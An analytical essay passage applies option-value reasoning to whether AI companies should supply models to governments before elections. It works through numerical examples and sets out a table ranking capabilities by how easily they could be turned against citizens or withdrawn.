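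### When withholding is also irreversible

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers projects that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. A country that preserves the land now can build on it later, but it can't restore a wilderness after building on it. If the country may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because the country can still act on what it learns. This value exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting.

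The same reasoning applies to a supplier asked to hand over a model's weights shortly before an election. In this illustrative example, the model brings benefits worth 10 before the election. Afterwards, there is an 80% chance that the next government behaves well and the model brings 40 more, and a 20% chance that the next government misuses it and does damage of 150. The expected value of supplying now is 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 150 = 12. Never supplying is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor supplying now.

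But the supplier can also wait for the result and supply only if the next government looks safe. It loses the early benefit of 10, but it has an 80% chance of gaining 40 and avoids the damage, for an expected value of 32. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than the better of the two immediate choices.

Now suppose that waiting is also dangerous. Without the model, the democracy has a 15% chance of falling permanently behind a hostile state, a loss of 200. Supplying the model now removes this danger. The last column of the table includes this danger.

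| Choice | Next government behaves well (80%) | Next government misuses it (20%) | Expected value | Expected value if delay risks a lasting hostile lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply now | 50 | −140 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait, then decide | 40 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Never supply | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

Waiting is better in one column and supplying is better in the other. The better choice changes when the chance of a lasting hostile lead passes 10%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within five points. So the theory doesn't automatically settle the matter when both choices close off options. Environmental economists faced the same problem with climate change, since cutting emissions spends money that can't be recovered and not cutting them commits the planet to warming. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and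 remarks that in a sense every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. In the AI case, supporters of waiting and supporters of supplying can each present their policy as the precaution.

Waiting also helps only if the supplier learns something. The two-period example assumes that the supplier learns everything it needs to know on election night. In practice, it learns who won but not how the winner will govern, so a supplier that waits until it is sure of the next government will wait indefinitely. Waiting is more useful when a particular question is about to be answered, such as whether a legislature will pass a limit on police searches or whether a defeated president will leave office.

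The value of waiting also runs out in a model of a different decision. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start reduces the running total of risk by 0.117. The same pause is worth less in later months, and after about 16 months it does more harm than good. By then the existing AI model is dangerous to keep using, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. At the start, a pause is worth more than twice as much if it moves computing power into safety research. Similarly, a supplier that delays a sale could use the time to build a version it can withdraw, but it gains little if it does nothing.

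How likely a lasting lead is depends on who would hold it. Amodei fears that a hostile state could gain a lead nobody can close, while leads between companies have so far been short. The objection also conflicts with the claim that another supplier would fill the gap. If rivals would replace a refusing supplier within months, its refusal can't give a hostile state a permanent advantage. Refusal risks that outcome only if the refusing company is far ahead of the others or many companies refuse together.

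The lead could also belong to a private company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies that keep their best systems for internal use could acquire intelligence and cyberattack abilities like a state's, without democratic checks. A government without strong AI would struggle to supervise such a company. Buying the company's AI may not solve this, because *AI Behind Closed Doors* also expects governments that depend on a company's AI to lose power to it. A government needs several suppliers or experts of its own to keep a company in check.

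### Supplying some capabilities and not others

A supplier can choose something between selling outright and refusing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology is improving. The business can commit at once, wait, or pay for a limited trial to learn more before deciding. The equivalent for a supplier is to offer a hosted service for a narrow purpose and a short term.

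In the earlier example, suppose a hosted trial brings benefits of 6 before the election instead of 10, and the supplier can end the trial if the next government misuses the AI. That government still does damage of 20 with the outputs it has kept. The trial's expected value is 6 + 32 − 4 = 34, slightly better than waiting. If the trial also cuts the chance of a lasting hostile lead from 15% to 5%, its expected value in that version of the example is 24, twice that of supplying now.

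This conclusion depends on the supplier's ability to end the trial. In the version with no hostile lead, waiting would be better if a government that misused the capabilities kept enough of them to do damage of more than 30, a fifth of the full amount. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a staged decision is an option only if the right to stop is credible and the possible loss is bounded. A trial that joins citizens' records meets neither condition, because the joined records remain after the trial ends.

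Suppliers can rank capabilities by how easily a government could use them against its own citizens and how easily anyone could withdraw them. The ratings in this table are judgements and would vary with the details of a system.

| Capability | How easily it turns inward | How easily it can be withdrawn | Reasonable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors for missiles and drones | Hard | Hard once delivered, though they age without updates | Supply |
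| Hosted tool that finds flaws in the state's own software | Moderately, since it could also find flaws in critics' phones | Easy | Supply, with limits on targets |
| Hosted drafting and translation for ministries | Moderately, since it reads whatever staff give it | Easy | Supply, and watch for bulk use |
| Foreign intelligence analysis on an isolated network | Easily, once it has domestic records | Hard | Supply if a statute keeps domestic records out |
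| Platform joining citizens' records across agencies | Easily | Very hard once somebody has matched the records | Keep agencies separate, or refuse |
| Autonomous weapons that can operate among civilians | Easily | Hard | Wait until several authorities share control |

Ranking by one criterion is misleading. During its negotiations with the Pentagon, OpenAI wanted to confine its models to the cloud and keep them out of "edge" devices such as autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Keeping a model in the cloud makes it easier to withdraw and keeps it out of a drone that has lost its connection. But the cloud is well suited to searching through citizens' records. Anthropic's two bans, by contrast, named dangerous uses, but the company couldn't enforce them.

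The second and third columns can also conflict, because stopping updates weakens a state's defences well before it weakens domestic surveillance. That is a reason to supply interceptors freely and restrict record-matching tools, even though a supplier can stop updates to either.

In the lower rows, refusal does the most good if the work is hard to replace. Several models can summarise a case file, but few firms have engineers who can match a whole population's records across incompatible systems. A firm that declines that job may delay it by years. A company that sells only a model has less influence, and can do more by supporting a law that covers its rivals too.

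Which row applies also depends on the client. Intelligence analysis that is acceptable for a state with independent courts becomes much harder to defend once the government starts replacing its judges. A supplier could publish in advance the events that would make it restrict a client, such as the dismissal of judges who ruled against the government or the postponement of an election. If the supplier applied the same list to every party, a government that lost access could not fairly claim that the supplier had sided with its opponents.
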